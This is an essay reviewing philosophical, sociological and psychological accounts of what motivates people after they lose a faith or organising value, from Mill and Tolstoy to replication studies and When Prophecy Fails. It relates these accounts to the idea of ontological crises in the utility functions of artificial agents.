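# What Motivates People After They Lose Their Faith, Meaning or Worldview, and What This Suggests About Artificial Agents

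## The question and four possible answers

Many people order their lives by one belief or aim, such as serving God or building a just society. Writers disagree about what motivates people when that belief or aim collapses. Some think pleasure and survival take over. Others think that people build new meaning, that they keep their old values under a new description, or that they lose their motivation. Psychologists of religion, psychiatrists and moral philosophers study this question. Since 2011, theorists of artificial agents have studied it too, because a machine's goals might one day no longer fit its model of the world.

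### Mill's crisis

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described such a collapse in himself in his *Autobiography* (1873). In the winter of 1821, aged fifteen, he read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, which judges acts and institutions by the happiness they produce. From then on he had what he called "an object in life; to be a reformer of the world." He even called Bentham's doctrine a religion, in one of the best senses of the word (quoted in Brookings' *Mill's Mind*). He made his own happiness depend on reform and thought this was safe, since there would always be more progress to make.

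In the autumn of 1826, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant. He realized that he would not, and wrote that he "seemed to have nothing left to live for."

Sleep did not help, and neither did the books he had always drawn strength from. He concluded that his love of mankind had worn out. He had lost his vanity and ambition along with his benevolence, and music, the one art he had loved since childhood, gave him no pleasure. Out of habit, he kept working and even wrote and gave speeches at his debating society. Of his four years of speaking there, this was the only one he later remembered almost nothing about. He told himself that he could not bear to live like this for more than about a year.

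Within half that time he happened to read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. In one scene Marmontel, a boy whose father has just died, resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, which convinced him that he could still feel. He first began to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and to feel a moderate excitement in working for the public good. He relapsed several times, sometimes for months. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems, and after that, by his own account, he came out of his depression completely and never fell back into it.

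He still held that happiness was the test of conduct and the purpose of life, but he now thought that people reach it only by aiming at something else. He had also come to think that people need to cultivate their feelings as much as their intellect.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It is one man's recollection, published 47 years after the event. Mill wrote that he was already in a "dull state of nerves", unable to enjoy much, when the question occurred to him, so the low mood may have produced the "No!" rather than the other way round. His own explanation was that the habit of analysis had dissolved the feelings his education had implanted in him. But Mazlish points out in *Mental Crisis* that throughout the crisis Mill was deeply involved in his father's book on psychology, which was built on the theory that feelings come from association. Mill may simply have used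 that theory to explain himself.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues instead that Mill broke down because he finally read Bentham's own writing closely and saw how poor it was. McCabe (2020) finds this unpersuasive in *John Stuart Mill and the Meaning of Life*, a review of Millgram's book. She also raises the possibility that Mill broke down because his father and Bentham had chosen his project for him in childhood. If so, his case may show little about people who chose their own project.

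### What collapses

An organising value is the belief or aim by which a person ranks and justifies other aims. Mill used reform to decide what to work on, and it was also the reason the work mattered to him. So when reform lost its appeal, he could not see how he would ever care about the means to it again.

A value collapses when it stops doing these jobs. A believer may conclude that there is no God to serve, or a revolutionary may decide that the revolution will never come. Mill, by contrast, never stopped thinking that reform was good and possible, but it no longer moved him. A change in what someone believes is therefore different from a change in how strongly anything moves them, even if the two often happen close together.

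Deconversion is losing or leaving a religious faith. A fallback drive is a motive that directs behaviour once the organising value no longer does, and bodily pleasure is the usual candidate. Reinterpretation is keeping a value by giving its central concept a new meaning that fits one's new worldview. For example, someone who no longer believes in a personal God may go on serving "the divine" and mean by it the good in other people.

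### The same question about machines

In AI theory, the question goes back to Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considered an agent that plans with a model of the world, called its ontology. The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a score to each possible state of the world in that model. If the agent learns enough to replace the model, the rule may not apply to the states of the new one. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goals are defined in terms of a world model it no longer accepts.

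His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. Then someone replaces its physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent still has its goal, but the goal refers to things that its new model may not contain.

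One way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal entirely by its own inputs, such as a reward signal. These inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc thought this unsatisfactory for machines, because their builders care about changes in the world and the signal is only a proxy for those. He added that humans and other animals rely on something similar in part, "but not entirely so". To the extent that people are motivated by pleasure and pain, they have a motive that no change of belief can make meaningless.

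De Blanc offered a provisional method for translating an old goal into a new model. He ended by arguing that humans go through ontological crises too, so researchers should find out what cognitive algorithms humans use to solve the problem.

The first responses made little progress on the human side. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example, in which the person goes through a deep crisis and then rebuilds a set of preferences. Wei Dai's post on the same forum, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, was sceptical of this example. He argued that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is hardly different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. By contrast, a household robot built to collect loose change would crash if someone "upgraded" its model to particle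 physics, because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains none. Dai thought humans mostly avoid this because they keep their everyday model and consult physics when they need to. He also left open the possibility that there may be no good answer for a full replacement.

A commenter under the post objected that it is far harder to deal with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it has parts. People who valued warmth could go on valuing it after learning that heat is the motion of particles, but a God who does not exist has no parts to value instead. The objection seems right, but Dai's point about size still holds, because only one item has been lost. How bad the loss is depends on how much else in the person's life depended on that item, which a small calculation can illustrate.

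### The four answers in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person cares about faith with a weight of 5, family with a weight of 2 and comfort with a weight of 1. Every act loses 1 point of value for the effort it takes. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the person acts only if at least one act is worth more than 0, and picks the act worth the most.

The person can choose among three acts. Serving the congregation scores 3 on faith, 1 on family and 0 on comfort, so its net value is 5×3 + 2×1 + 1×0 − 1 = 16. An evening with the family scores 1, 3 and 1, for a net value of 11. Drinking scores 0, 0 and 2, for a net value of 1. The person therefore serves the congregation. Their faith then collapses in one of four ways.

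| What changes | Congregation | Family evening | Drinking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 | 11 | 1 | Serves the congregation |
| (a) Faith goes | 1 | 6 | 1 | Stays with the family |
| (b) Faith goes and takes family with it | −1 | 0 | 1 | Drinks |
| (c) Every weight shrinks to a twentieth | −0.15 | −0.4 | −0.9 | Nothing |
| (d) The faith weight moves to service to others | 16 | 11 | 1 | Serves the congregation |

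**Pleasure takes over** only in (b). If the person loses only their faith, they do not start drinking, because they already loved their family and that love is now their strongest motive. They would start drinking only if family had mattered to them solely because of their faith, for example if they saw marriage and children purely as duties to God. Comfort would then guide them because it was the only motive left, even though it was no stronger than before.

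An observer could not have told from the person's earlier conduct whether to expect (a) or (b), because the weights were 5, 2 and 1 in both cases and the choices were the same. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the general point with the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Predicting which values survive a collapse requires knowing which ones depend on others.

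*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) works out which parts of a utility function an agent has to revise when its beliefs about causes change, and which parts it can keep. If you learn that a headache pill has no effect, your reason to take it should no longer depend on whether your head hurts, but you can still value being free of pain as much as before. A believer who prays for a cure and then stops believing that prayer works is in much the same position. But the principle covers only things that can be causes or effects, and Vassend gives the claim that utilitarianism is true as an example of what it excludes. "Kindness is good because God commands it" looks like another such claim, so the principle doesn't settle whether someone who believes it should stop valuing kindness after losing their belief in God.

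A commenter under Dai's post raised an extreme version of the problem. Suppose the person ranks pleasing God above everything else, however small the gain, so that family and comfort matter only as tie-breakers. If they stop believing in God, all their choices will depend on preferences that had almost never made a difference before. Such a person may have little idea what they will turn out to want.

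**Motivation fails** in (c), the change closest to what Mill reported of his winter. The three acts keep the same order, with the congregation still the least bad, but none is worth the effort. This happens only if the effort required stays the same. If it shrank to a twentieth along with the weights, the values would be 0.8, 0.55 and 0.05, and the person would go on exactly as before. Weaker wants and greater effort look the same from outside, because leaving the weights alone and raising the effort from 1 to 20 produces the same inaction. Clinical studies of depression have to separate the two by other means.

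Small pleasures also go first. As the weights shrink, drinking stops being worthwhile once they fall below half their old size, while serving the congregation stays worthwhile until they fall below about a seventeenth. So on this model, we shouldn't expect someone who is losing motivation across the board to fall back on comfort. Real people also drink to dull distress, which the example leaves out. It leaves out habit too, but that is easy to add. If long practice halves the effort of serving the congregation, the act is still worth 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 with the shrunken weights, and the person keeps serving without much caring, rather like Mill at his debating society.

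**Old values survive** in (d), where the weight of 5 moves from faith to something new. *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, recommends a similar move for things that turn out to have parts. Someone can sincerely keep the old value and still act differently, because the old ranking holds only as long as the acts score about the same on the new object as they did on the old one. Suppose the new object is service to others, and much of the work for the congregation was preparing worship, so the work scores 1 on service where it used to score 3 on faith. Its value drops to 6, the family evening stays at 11, and the person stays home.

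**New meaning** adds a term, and it has no row in the table because it takes time. Suppose that after (a) the person discovers local politics, and an evening of campaigning scores 3 on this new value and nothing on the others. The evening is worth 2 if the new value has a weight of 1, and 5 if the weight is 2. Only at a weight of 3, when it is worth 8, does it beat the family evening's 6. So the new value can grow for some time before it changes how the person spends their evenings. Those who believe in rebuilding need to explain what the new weight grows out of, and what other motive gets the person to go campaigning until it has grown.

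For any study of people who leave a church, fall into depression or live through the collapse of a regime, we can ask which of these changes the people underwent. A ranking of people's values would miss (c), since the order does not change. In the example, church attendance would fall in (a), (b) and (c), and perhaps in (d). To tell the four apart, a researcher would need to know what people did with the free evening, how much effort they were still willing to make for anything, and why they had cared about their families, ideally from asking them before they lost their faith.

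## The view that pleasure, comfort and survival take over

People who lose the belief that ordered their lives still get hungry, feel pain and fear danger. Hunger doesn't come from a religion or a political theory, so it should survive the loss of either. De Blanc had the same thing in mind when he said that pleasure and pain partly protect humans from ontological crises.

The argument that these motives take over also depends on the idea that the organising value had restrained them, by giving the person reasons to fast, save money or risk their life. On this view, once the value is gone, the bodily motives determine what the person does. Sigmund Freud made a bold claim of this kind about hunger, which the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl quotes in *The Case for a Tragic Optimism* (1984). Freud wrote that if a group of very different people are starved, "all individual differences will blur" as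 their hunger grows.

That is the weak step, because a motive can survive without becoming dominant. In the invented example, the believer who lost only their faith went home to their family and didn't drink. Appetite may not survive either, since Mill stopped enjoying even music. Hunger also motivates little once a person has eaten. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote in *Suicide* (1897) that an animal wants nothing more once its body has replaced what it used up, and he thought that people's bodily appetites reach a limit too. Hunger and fear therefore can't explain what a safe and well-fed person does with the rest of the day. Anyone who thinks that pleasure takes over in such a life has to explain where the additional desire comes from.

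### Tolstoy's four ways out

In *A Confession* (1882), the Russian novelist Tolstoy described the despair he fell into after concluding that life was senseless. Science gave him no answer, so he looked at how people of his own class and education coped. He pictured a traveller hanging from a shrub while mice gnaw at it and a dragon waits below, with a few drops of honey within reach.

Some people, Tolstoy thought, were ignorant and had never noticed the dragon or the mice. Others knew that life was hopeless and enjoyed the honey while they could, which he called epicureanism. A few killed themselves, which he called the way of strength. The rest knew that life was senseless but went on living out of weakness, as if they were waiting for something. Tolstoy put himself in this last group. He still washed, dressed, dined, talked and even wrote books, but he found it repulsive.

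Tolstoy said that most of his circle were epicureans. If he was right, pleasure was the usual response among well-off Russians who had understood the problem. But he thought it worked only for people who had more comfort than hardship, and whose imaginations were dull enough to let them forget that they owed their comforts to luck and would lose them to sickness, old age and death. His own imagination was too vivid for this. On this account, people can live for pleasure only as long as they avoid thinking about the problem that led them to it.

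Tolstoy was guessing at other people's thoughts from their behaviour, while in despair himself, and he couldn't know which of them had lost a belief and which had never had one. He was also inconsistent about Solomon. He first quotes him as the model epicurean, who found nothing better than to eat, drink and be merry, but later in the same chapter he puts him with Schopenhauer among those who go on living though they know life is a stupid joke. The two groups are easy to confuse because people in both eat and drink, and they differ in whether those pleasures are what keeps them going.

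His own case is more useful as evidence about survival. By his own reasoning he should have killed himself, but he didn't. At the time he called this weakness and clinging to life, as the biological argument predicts. Looking back, he attributed it to a vague doubt about his reasoning, since ordinary people had long known the argument that life is vain and had gone on living. We can't tell from the text which explanation is true, because a fear of death and a suspicion that he had made a mistake would have kept him alive equally well.

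### Durkheim and the missing limit

Durkheim's explanation for the extra wanting starts from the idea that a creature can be content only if its wants are in proportion to what it can get. An animal's body limits its wants, but he argued that nothing in the human body or mind fixes how much comfort, luxury or status is enough. Left to itself, he wrote, the human capacity for feeling is "an insatiable and bottomless abyss". His evidence was that people's wants for comfort, luxury and status had grown throughout history without harming their average health.

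Durkheim thought that limitless wants make people miserable, because someone walking towards an infinitely distant goal never gets any closer. He also thought that people cannot set their own limits, because they respect only limits they consider just and that come from an authority above them, which for him was society. People in a society roughly agree on how well a labourer or a rich man ought to live, and most want about as much as is thought right for their position. An economic crash or sudden boom upsets these expectations, and new ones take time to form. Durkheim used the term anomie for this condition, in which shared norms no longer guide what people want or how much they consider enough.

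Religion once helped limit people's wants. It taught the poor that God had assigned each class its share and would compensate them in the next world, and it reminded the rich that worldly interests were not everything. So on Durkheim's account, a society that loses its religion loses a limit on its other wants as well as an aim. The invented example left this out, because it kept the weight on comfort at 1 after the believer lost faith. Drinking would beat the family evening only if that weight rose above 6. Durkheim believed that wants could grow like this.

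Durkheim's evidence came from suicide statistics. In Vienna, suicides rose from 153 in 1873 to 216 in 1874, when a financial crisis was at its height. Suicides also rose in good times. Italy's rate was roughly stable from 1866 to 1870, then rose by 36 per cent by 1877, during a boom that followed unification. Suicide was rare in poor places such as Ireland and Calabria, and Spain had a tenth as many suicides as France. In France, the rate was 440 per million for people in trade and 240 for people in farming. Durkheim concluded that any sudden change in people's circumstances, for better or worse, removed the limits on what they wanted, and that this, rather than hardship, caused the increases in suicide.

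The Vienna jump is hard to dismiss, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Poor and rich regions differ in much besides money, and Durkheim didn't try to separate out those differences here. Suicides in France were also already rising by about 2 per cent a year, so increases after good events as well as bad ones aren't surprising. The most serious gap is that the figures don't measure how much people wanted, and Durkheim inferred their insatiable appetites to explain the deaths.

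Even if he was right about all of it, he was not describing a retreat to comfort and survival. In his account, people come to crave novelties and unfamiliar pleasures, which lose their appeal as soon as they are known. Then they tire and their desire to live weakens, whereas people who had fallen back on survival would hold on to life.

Anomie may also be the wrong part of Durkheim's theory to apply to someone who has lost a faith. He distinguished anomic suicide from egoistic suicide, in which people are too weakly tied to a common life and no longer see any purpose or meaning in what they do. He found anomic suicide mainly in trade and industry, and egoistic suicide mainly in the intellectual professions. Mill's crisis looks much more like the egoistic type.

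### Merton's five adaptations

In *Social Structure and Anomie*, the American sociologist Merton (1938) rejected the view, which he thought too many of his colleagues held, that misconduct comes from biological drives that break through when social control weakens. He argued that people's goals come mostly from their culture. American culture, for example, taught everyone to want wealth and taught them which ways of getting it were acceptable, but for many people those ways did not work. Merton listed five ways people adapt to this conflict between the goal and the approved means.

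| Adaptation | The culture's goal | The approved means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Keeps | Keeps | Working for success by accepted routes |
| Innovation | Keeps | Drops | Getting rich through organised crime, like Al Capone |
| Ritualism | Drops | Keeps | Giving up on success but following all the rules |
| Retreatism | Drops | Drops | Vagrants, chronic drunkards, drug addicts |
| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | Trying to bring about a new social order |

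Of Merton's five adaptations, retreatism comes closest to the view that pleasure takes over, and he thought it was the rarest. He thought conformity was the most common, because a society could not otherwise hold together. He gave no counts, and his argument is about stable societies, so we can infer little from it about how common retreatism becomes when a society is falling apart.

Merton's account of crime is a stronger objection to the biological argument. He drew on Joseph Lohman's study of the vice districts on Chicago's near north side, where almost the only legitimate work was manual labour. That work paid badly and carried a stigma, while organised vice offered a high income. Merton argued that the people who turned to vice had absorbed the American ideal of success and were pursuing it by the route open to them, rather than giving in to unrestrained greed and lust. He added that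 poverty and crime were less closely linked in southeastern Europe than in the United States, although the European poor seemed to have even less chance of rising. He thought this was because poor Europeans had not learned to measure themselves by the same standard of success as everyone else. So when people chase money after the old rules have weakened, they may be pursuing their culture's most orthodox value, and their behaviour doesn't show that their drives have taken over.

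Merton's theory, though, is about people who believe in success but are blocked from achieving it. Even his retreatists start out believing in it. They have taken both the goal and the rules to heart, but they cannot reach the goal honestly and cannot bring themselves to cheat, so they give up on both. Someone who has concluded that God does not exist is in a different position, because they no longer think there is a goal to reach.

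The scheme is still useful as a list of responses to look for. Mill's habit of giving speeches he did not care about resembles ritualism, and rebellion resembles the building of new meaning. Merton expected people whose upbringing had only half instilled the rules to innovate, and people who had absorbed them to an extreme to become ritualists. He also warned that these are responses to particular situations, not types of person. The same man might drink in the evenings and keep every rule at the office, so a researcher who looked only at the drinking would misjudge him.

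### Frankl's existential vacuum

Frankl survived Auschwitz and other concentration camps and founded logotherapy, a form of psychotherapy that helps patients find meaning in their lives. In *Logotherapy in a Nutshell*, he held that the primary human motive is the search for meaning, which he called the will to meaning. He contrasted this view with Freud's psychology, which centred on pleasure, and Alfred Adler's, which centred on the striving for superiority.

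When people cannot satisfy their need for meaning, Frankl argued, they fall into an "existential vacuum", an inner emptiness that shows itself mainly as boredom. He thought it was widespread in the twentieth century because humans had long ago lost the instincts that tell an animal what to do, and were now losing the traditions that had replaced them. He described a "Sunday neurosis", a depression that sets in when the busy week ends and people notice how little their lives contain. He thought some people make up for the missing meaning with power, including money, which he considered its most primitive form, and others with pleasure, especially sex.

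Frankl and Durkheim describe much the same behaviour, but they disagree about its cause. Durkheim thought the appetite for more had always been there and had lost its limit. Frankl thought it grows because something else is missing. If Frankl is right, people who find a purpose should lose interest in excess without anyone restraining them. Durkheim did not expect this, and wrote that people can give society everything social in them and still be unable to control their desires. To decide between them, a researcher would have to follow people who had found a new purpose and see whether they indulged less.

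Frankl reported that 25 per cent of his European students and 60 per cent of his American ones showed the existential vacuum to a "more-or-less marked degree", but he did not explain how he measured it. He also cited a survey by Johns Hopkins researchers of 7,948 students at 48 American colleges. In it, 78 per cent said that their first goal was to find a purpose and meaning in life, and 16 per cent marked making a lot of money as very important. People may sincerely say that they want meaning and still be moved by other things, so the survey doesn't establish which motive is basic.

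Frankl's observations in the camps bear on the question more directly. LitCharts' *Man's Search for Meaning*, a study guide to his memoir, reports that he noticed a prisoner had given up on life when the man smoked a cigarette he had been carefully saving. A man who expected to need the cigarette later would have kept it. This is the clearest example in Frankl of pleasure replacing purpose, and here it did so at the expense of survival.

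Yet Frankl also imagined a case that points the other way, in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces. A guard offers a condemned man any food he likes, but the man refuses everything because he will be a corpse in a few hours and the pleasure seems pointless. Frankl concluded that pleasure cannot give life meaning, because we all die. But neither the prisoner nor the condemned man had a future, and only the prisoner took the pleasure. Frankl's theory allows for either response and doesn't predict which to expect.

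Frankl replied more sharply to Freud's claim that hunger makes everybody alike. Freud's patients, he wrote, lay on plush couches and not in the filth of Auschwitz, where people became more different from one another and revealed themselves as "both the swine and the saints". The web page *Victor Frankl* reproduces a passage in which he remembers men who walked through the huts comforting others and giving away their last piece of bread. A few such men are enough to refute Freud's claim, but not the weaker claim that hunger governs most people, and Frankl himself said that decent people were a minority. The prisoners had lost their freedom and food, but not necessarily their beliefs. The men who gave away their bread may have been the ones who kept their faith.

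### Experiments on boredom

Researchers cannot take away a person's worldview in a laboratory, but they can make people bored. Psychologists in Limerick, Ireland, treated boredom as a small-scale loss of purpose and predicted that bored people would eat to stop thinking about themselves, especially if they were prone to self-reflection.

They first asked 33 people, 30 of them women, to keep a diary for a week. Each evening the participants rated how boring the day had been on a seven-point scale and recorded what they had eaten. On days that were one standard deviation (about 1.6 points) more boring, they ate roughly 100 more calories. The link remained after the psychologists allowed for stress, mood and body mass. But a diary cannot show whether boredom led to the eating, and people may remember their snacks better on dull days.

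Two experiments tested the direction of the link. In one, 79 students solved a puzzle in which they connected either cows and chickens to troughs and coops, or circles and rectangles to triangles and squares. A pilot group had found the version with shapes more boring. The students then rated their desire for a snack on a seven-point scale. Those who had done the boring version scored less than half a point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An effect appeared only when the psychologists took self-awareness into account. Among students given the boring version, those one standard deviation higher in self-awareness rated their desire for a snack about 1.1 points higher, while among the others self-awareness made no clear difference. This pattern only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

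In the other experiment, 44 students watched a 15-minute film, either a boring one about fish farming or a sad one about cruelty to dolphins, with ten cherry tomatoes, ten sweets and ten crackers in front of them. The pattern was similar. Among those who watched the fish-farming film, people ate about one more tomato and two-thirds of a sweet more for each standard deviation higher they scored on self-awareness. Self-awareness made no clear difference among those who watched the sad film, or to the number of crackers eaten, which a pilot group had rated the least exciting of the three foods. Boredom alone did not reliably increase the number of tomatoes people ate. The published figure for its overall effect on sweets is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one from the puzzle experiment, including a term that depends on sample size and doesn't fit 44 people.

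The experiments therefore suggest only that some bored people indulge themselves, and by small amounts. The samples were too small to give a precise estimate of an effect that depends on personality. Work by Sandi Mann, Faye Ibbitson and Ben Edwards at the University of Lancashire adds some support for the link between boredom and snacking. They had 52 people copy out the same letters over and over and compared their food preferences before and after. They also let 45 people eat from bowls of snacks during a boring or a funny video. They concluded that campaigns for healthier eating need to take boredom into account. These studies used different tasks from the ones in Limerick, so they are related evidence and not a replication.

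Another experiment tested whether bored people are looking for pleasure. Discover Magazine reports that researchers gave some bored participants M&Ms and others a device for giving themselves painful electric shocks. If people eat out of boredom because they want something enjoyable, they should leave the device alone. But both the chocolates and the shocks were popular, and the researchers concluded that bored people eat to break the monotony, not for the pleasure of the food. This fits Durkheim's account of a thirst for "nameless sensations" and Frankl's account of a flight from emptiness better than the idea that people fall back on comfort. However, the participants were bored only briefly and knew it would end. A person who has lost their purpose for good may get used to the monotony or find a better way to deal with it.

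## The view that people rebuild meaning

Boredom in a laboratory lasts a quarter of an hour, but over months or years, many psychologists expect a person who has lost their purpose to build another. They think, as Frankl did, that people need their lives to make sense. In the invented example, this new purpose was the weight that grew after the believer lost their faith. Several theories try to explain what causes this.

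### Repairing a picture of the world

In *Shattered Assumptions* (1992), the American psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman drew on her work with victims of crime, accidents and illness to argue that most people assume that the world is benevolent, that what happens in it makes sense, and that they themselves are worthy. They form these assumptions in early childhood and rarely test them. A trauma contradicts them so directly that the victim cannot absorb it, which causes much of the terror and disorientation that follows. The victim can no longer believe the old assumptions but can hardly bear to believe that nothing is safe. On her account, people recover by slowly building new assumptions that leave room for the event but still let them trust most people most of the time.

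Crystal Park, another American psychologist, set out a more general model in 2010. In it, people have global goals and global beliefs, such as that God protects the faithful, and they also form a view of what a particular event means. If that view conflicts with their global beliefs or goals, they feel distress, which grows with the size of the conflict and drives them to reduce it. Suppose a devout mother loses a child. She can change her view of the death, perhaps by deciding that God had a reason for it, or she can change her view of God. Either should reduce her distress. Park distinguished the search for meaning from its result, since someone can search for years and find nothing.

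The model is hard to refute. Whatever the mother ends up believing, a supporter can say that she has revised either her view of the death or her view of God, and that if she is still distressed, the process hasn't finished. It would count as evidence against the model if many people had a large gap and made no effort to close it, and some people who lack meaning don't seem to look for any.

This view also fits bereavement better than deconversion. A believer who concludes from reading and argument that there is no God has no painful event to reconcile with the belief, but is left with the goal of serving God. Park's model can treat this as a clash between a goal and a belief. It predicts that the person will drop or change the goal, but not what they will want instead.

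### Compensating with something else

Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs made a more specific prediction in their meaning maintenance model (2006). They defined meaning as the relations people expect to hold between things, such as between effort and reward. They argued that when something breaks one set of expectations, people commit more strongly to another, even an unrelated one. In the invented example, the believer's weight on family might rise from 2 to 3 after they lose their faith, which would raise the value of the family evening from 6 to 9. The believer would care more about family, which they already valued, without finding a new purpose.

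Proulx and Heine tested this in 2008 by having another woman in the same clothes replace the experimenter halfway through a session. Most participants didn't notice. They then set bail for a woman arrested for prostitution. Participants whose experimenter had been replaced set it higher than those who had the same experimenter throughout, which Proulx and Heine took as a sign that they were holding more firmly to a moral rule. In a further experiment, people who read an absurd story adapted from Kafka were then better than others at identifying letter strings that followed a hidden pattern. This result is closer to a search for new meaning, because the participants had no earlier belief about the letter strings to return to.

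The bail task came from a rival, terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They held that people cling to a worldview because it protects them from the fear of death by letting them feel part of something that will outlast them. In the best-known test, 22 municipal court judges in Arizona filled in a questionnaire, which for half of them included questions about their own death. The judges who were asked about death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, and the others set an average of $50. Heine and his colleagues count death as one threat to meaning among many. Terror management theorists reply that other threats work by bringing death closer to mind.

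If people need a worldview to protect them from the fear of death, losing a belief in heaven should hurt more than losing a belief in reform, and the replacement should offer some way to live on, such as through children, a nation or a body of work. If they need only order, a strict diet might be enough to replace the lost belief.

The experiments are too unreliable to settle this. A 2010 review of 277 terror management experiments found a fairly large average effect, but journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. *Many Labs 4* (2022) then repeated a 1994 study in which American students who had thought about their own death became more favourable to an author who praised the United States than to one who criticised it. Its 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders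 of the theory objected that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required, and they found an effect in a subset of the advised laboratories. Statisticians who reran the analysis under many combinations of exclusion rules still found little support for the effect, so the defenders' result seems to depend on their choice of subset.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea, compensatory control, which holds that people who feel they have lost control over their lives turn to belief in a God who is in control. In the original experiment, people who recalled an event they could not control expressed more belief in a controlling God afterwards. Hoogeveen's team, which included one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Recalling such an event didn't increase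 belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more strongly in such a God, but the Dutch showed no such link. The link among Americans may well be real, but it isn't enough to establish whether the feeling led to the belief.

Neither project tested the experimenter swap or the Kafka story. But those experiments use the same design, a brief threat followed by a seemingly unrelated judgement, and that design has done badly in large samples. Even if their results held up, reading a strange story does not make a student lose a worldview.

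### Growth remembered and growth measured

People who have been through a disaster often say it changed them for the better. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun called this post-traumatic growth, and in 1996 published a 21-item questionnaire to measure it. Respondents rate how much the crisis changed them, for instance in their closeness to others, their sense of strength or their priorities in life. Scores are often high, and many readers take them as proof that people rebuild meaning.

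To answer the questionnaire, people have to remember what they were like before the crisis, compare that with what they are like now, and judge how much of the difference the crisis caused. Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) tested the accuracy of these answers by measuring students twice on the same areas of life. Between the two measurements, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. Their scores on the growth questionnaire were mostly unrelated to how much they had actually changed. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed, while those whose scores on the areas of life had improved had become less distressed. Students who reported more growth also tended to look for the good side of bad events.

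A few weeks is a short time to rebuild a life, so these students may have been reporting what they hoped for. Judith Mangelsdorf and colleagues (2019) pooled 122 longitudinal studies of major life events, many covering longer periods. People gained somewhat in self-esteem, relationships and mastery after both good and bad events, which suggests that time or ordinary development accounts for part of the gain. There was no real growth in meaning or spirituality. This is the hardest result in the literature to reconcile with the view that people rebuild meaning after a loss, though the average may combine people who gained a purpose with others who lost one.

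### When Prophecy Fails

For decades, the standard account of how people respond when a belief collapses came from a study of a small group near Chicago. Dorothy Martin, a housewife, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages, including a warning that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were supposed to rescue the believers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

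*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group had shown little interest in recruits before the date. The saucers didn't come, and early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers then telephoned newspapers they had been turning away. Festinger and his co-authors explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. They argued that the members had given up too much to admit a mistake, so they tried to win converts, whose agreement would make the belief easier to hold. The members seemed to have more purpose after their belief failed in public than before.

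Festinger's papers have since become available. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares them with the book and concludes that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this.

Kelly makes a strong case that the group recruited before the flood date. In April 1954, Martin recorded messages telling her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent out an announcement of the prophecy in August. The book reported that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients had published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine. Martin also tried to recruit local high school students, which annoyed police and parents. The psychologists judged similar episodes differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this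 as a sign of how little the group recruited. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half on a visiting air force sergeant, which the book presents as energetic recruiting.

Some of Kelly's evidence is less clear than he suggests. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so Festinger could count this recruiting as a response to a first disappointment. Kelly's objection that the theory's timetable moves to suit the data is fair, but Riecken's note doesn't show what the group was like before anything had gone wrong, as the evidence from the spring and summer does.

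The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged her. Another observer won the group's trust by claiming that she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said that his faith was failing and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech about all he had given up, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing the message that saved the prophecy.

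Laughead's speech is still striking evidence for dissonance, because he gave his losses as the reason he had to believe, as Festinger had predicted. But a man he revered had just begged him for reassurance, so we can't tell whether he would have said the same thing alone.

An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled defends the prophecy or the message that explained away its failure. Her group in Chicago dissolved, which Festinger and his co-authors blamed on legal trouble, since Martin left the city under threat of commitment to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. That trouble surely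 helped to scatter the group, but it can't explain why Martin never told her new and receptive students about the flood.

### Replies to Kelly

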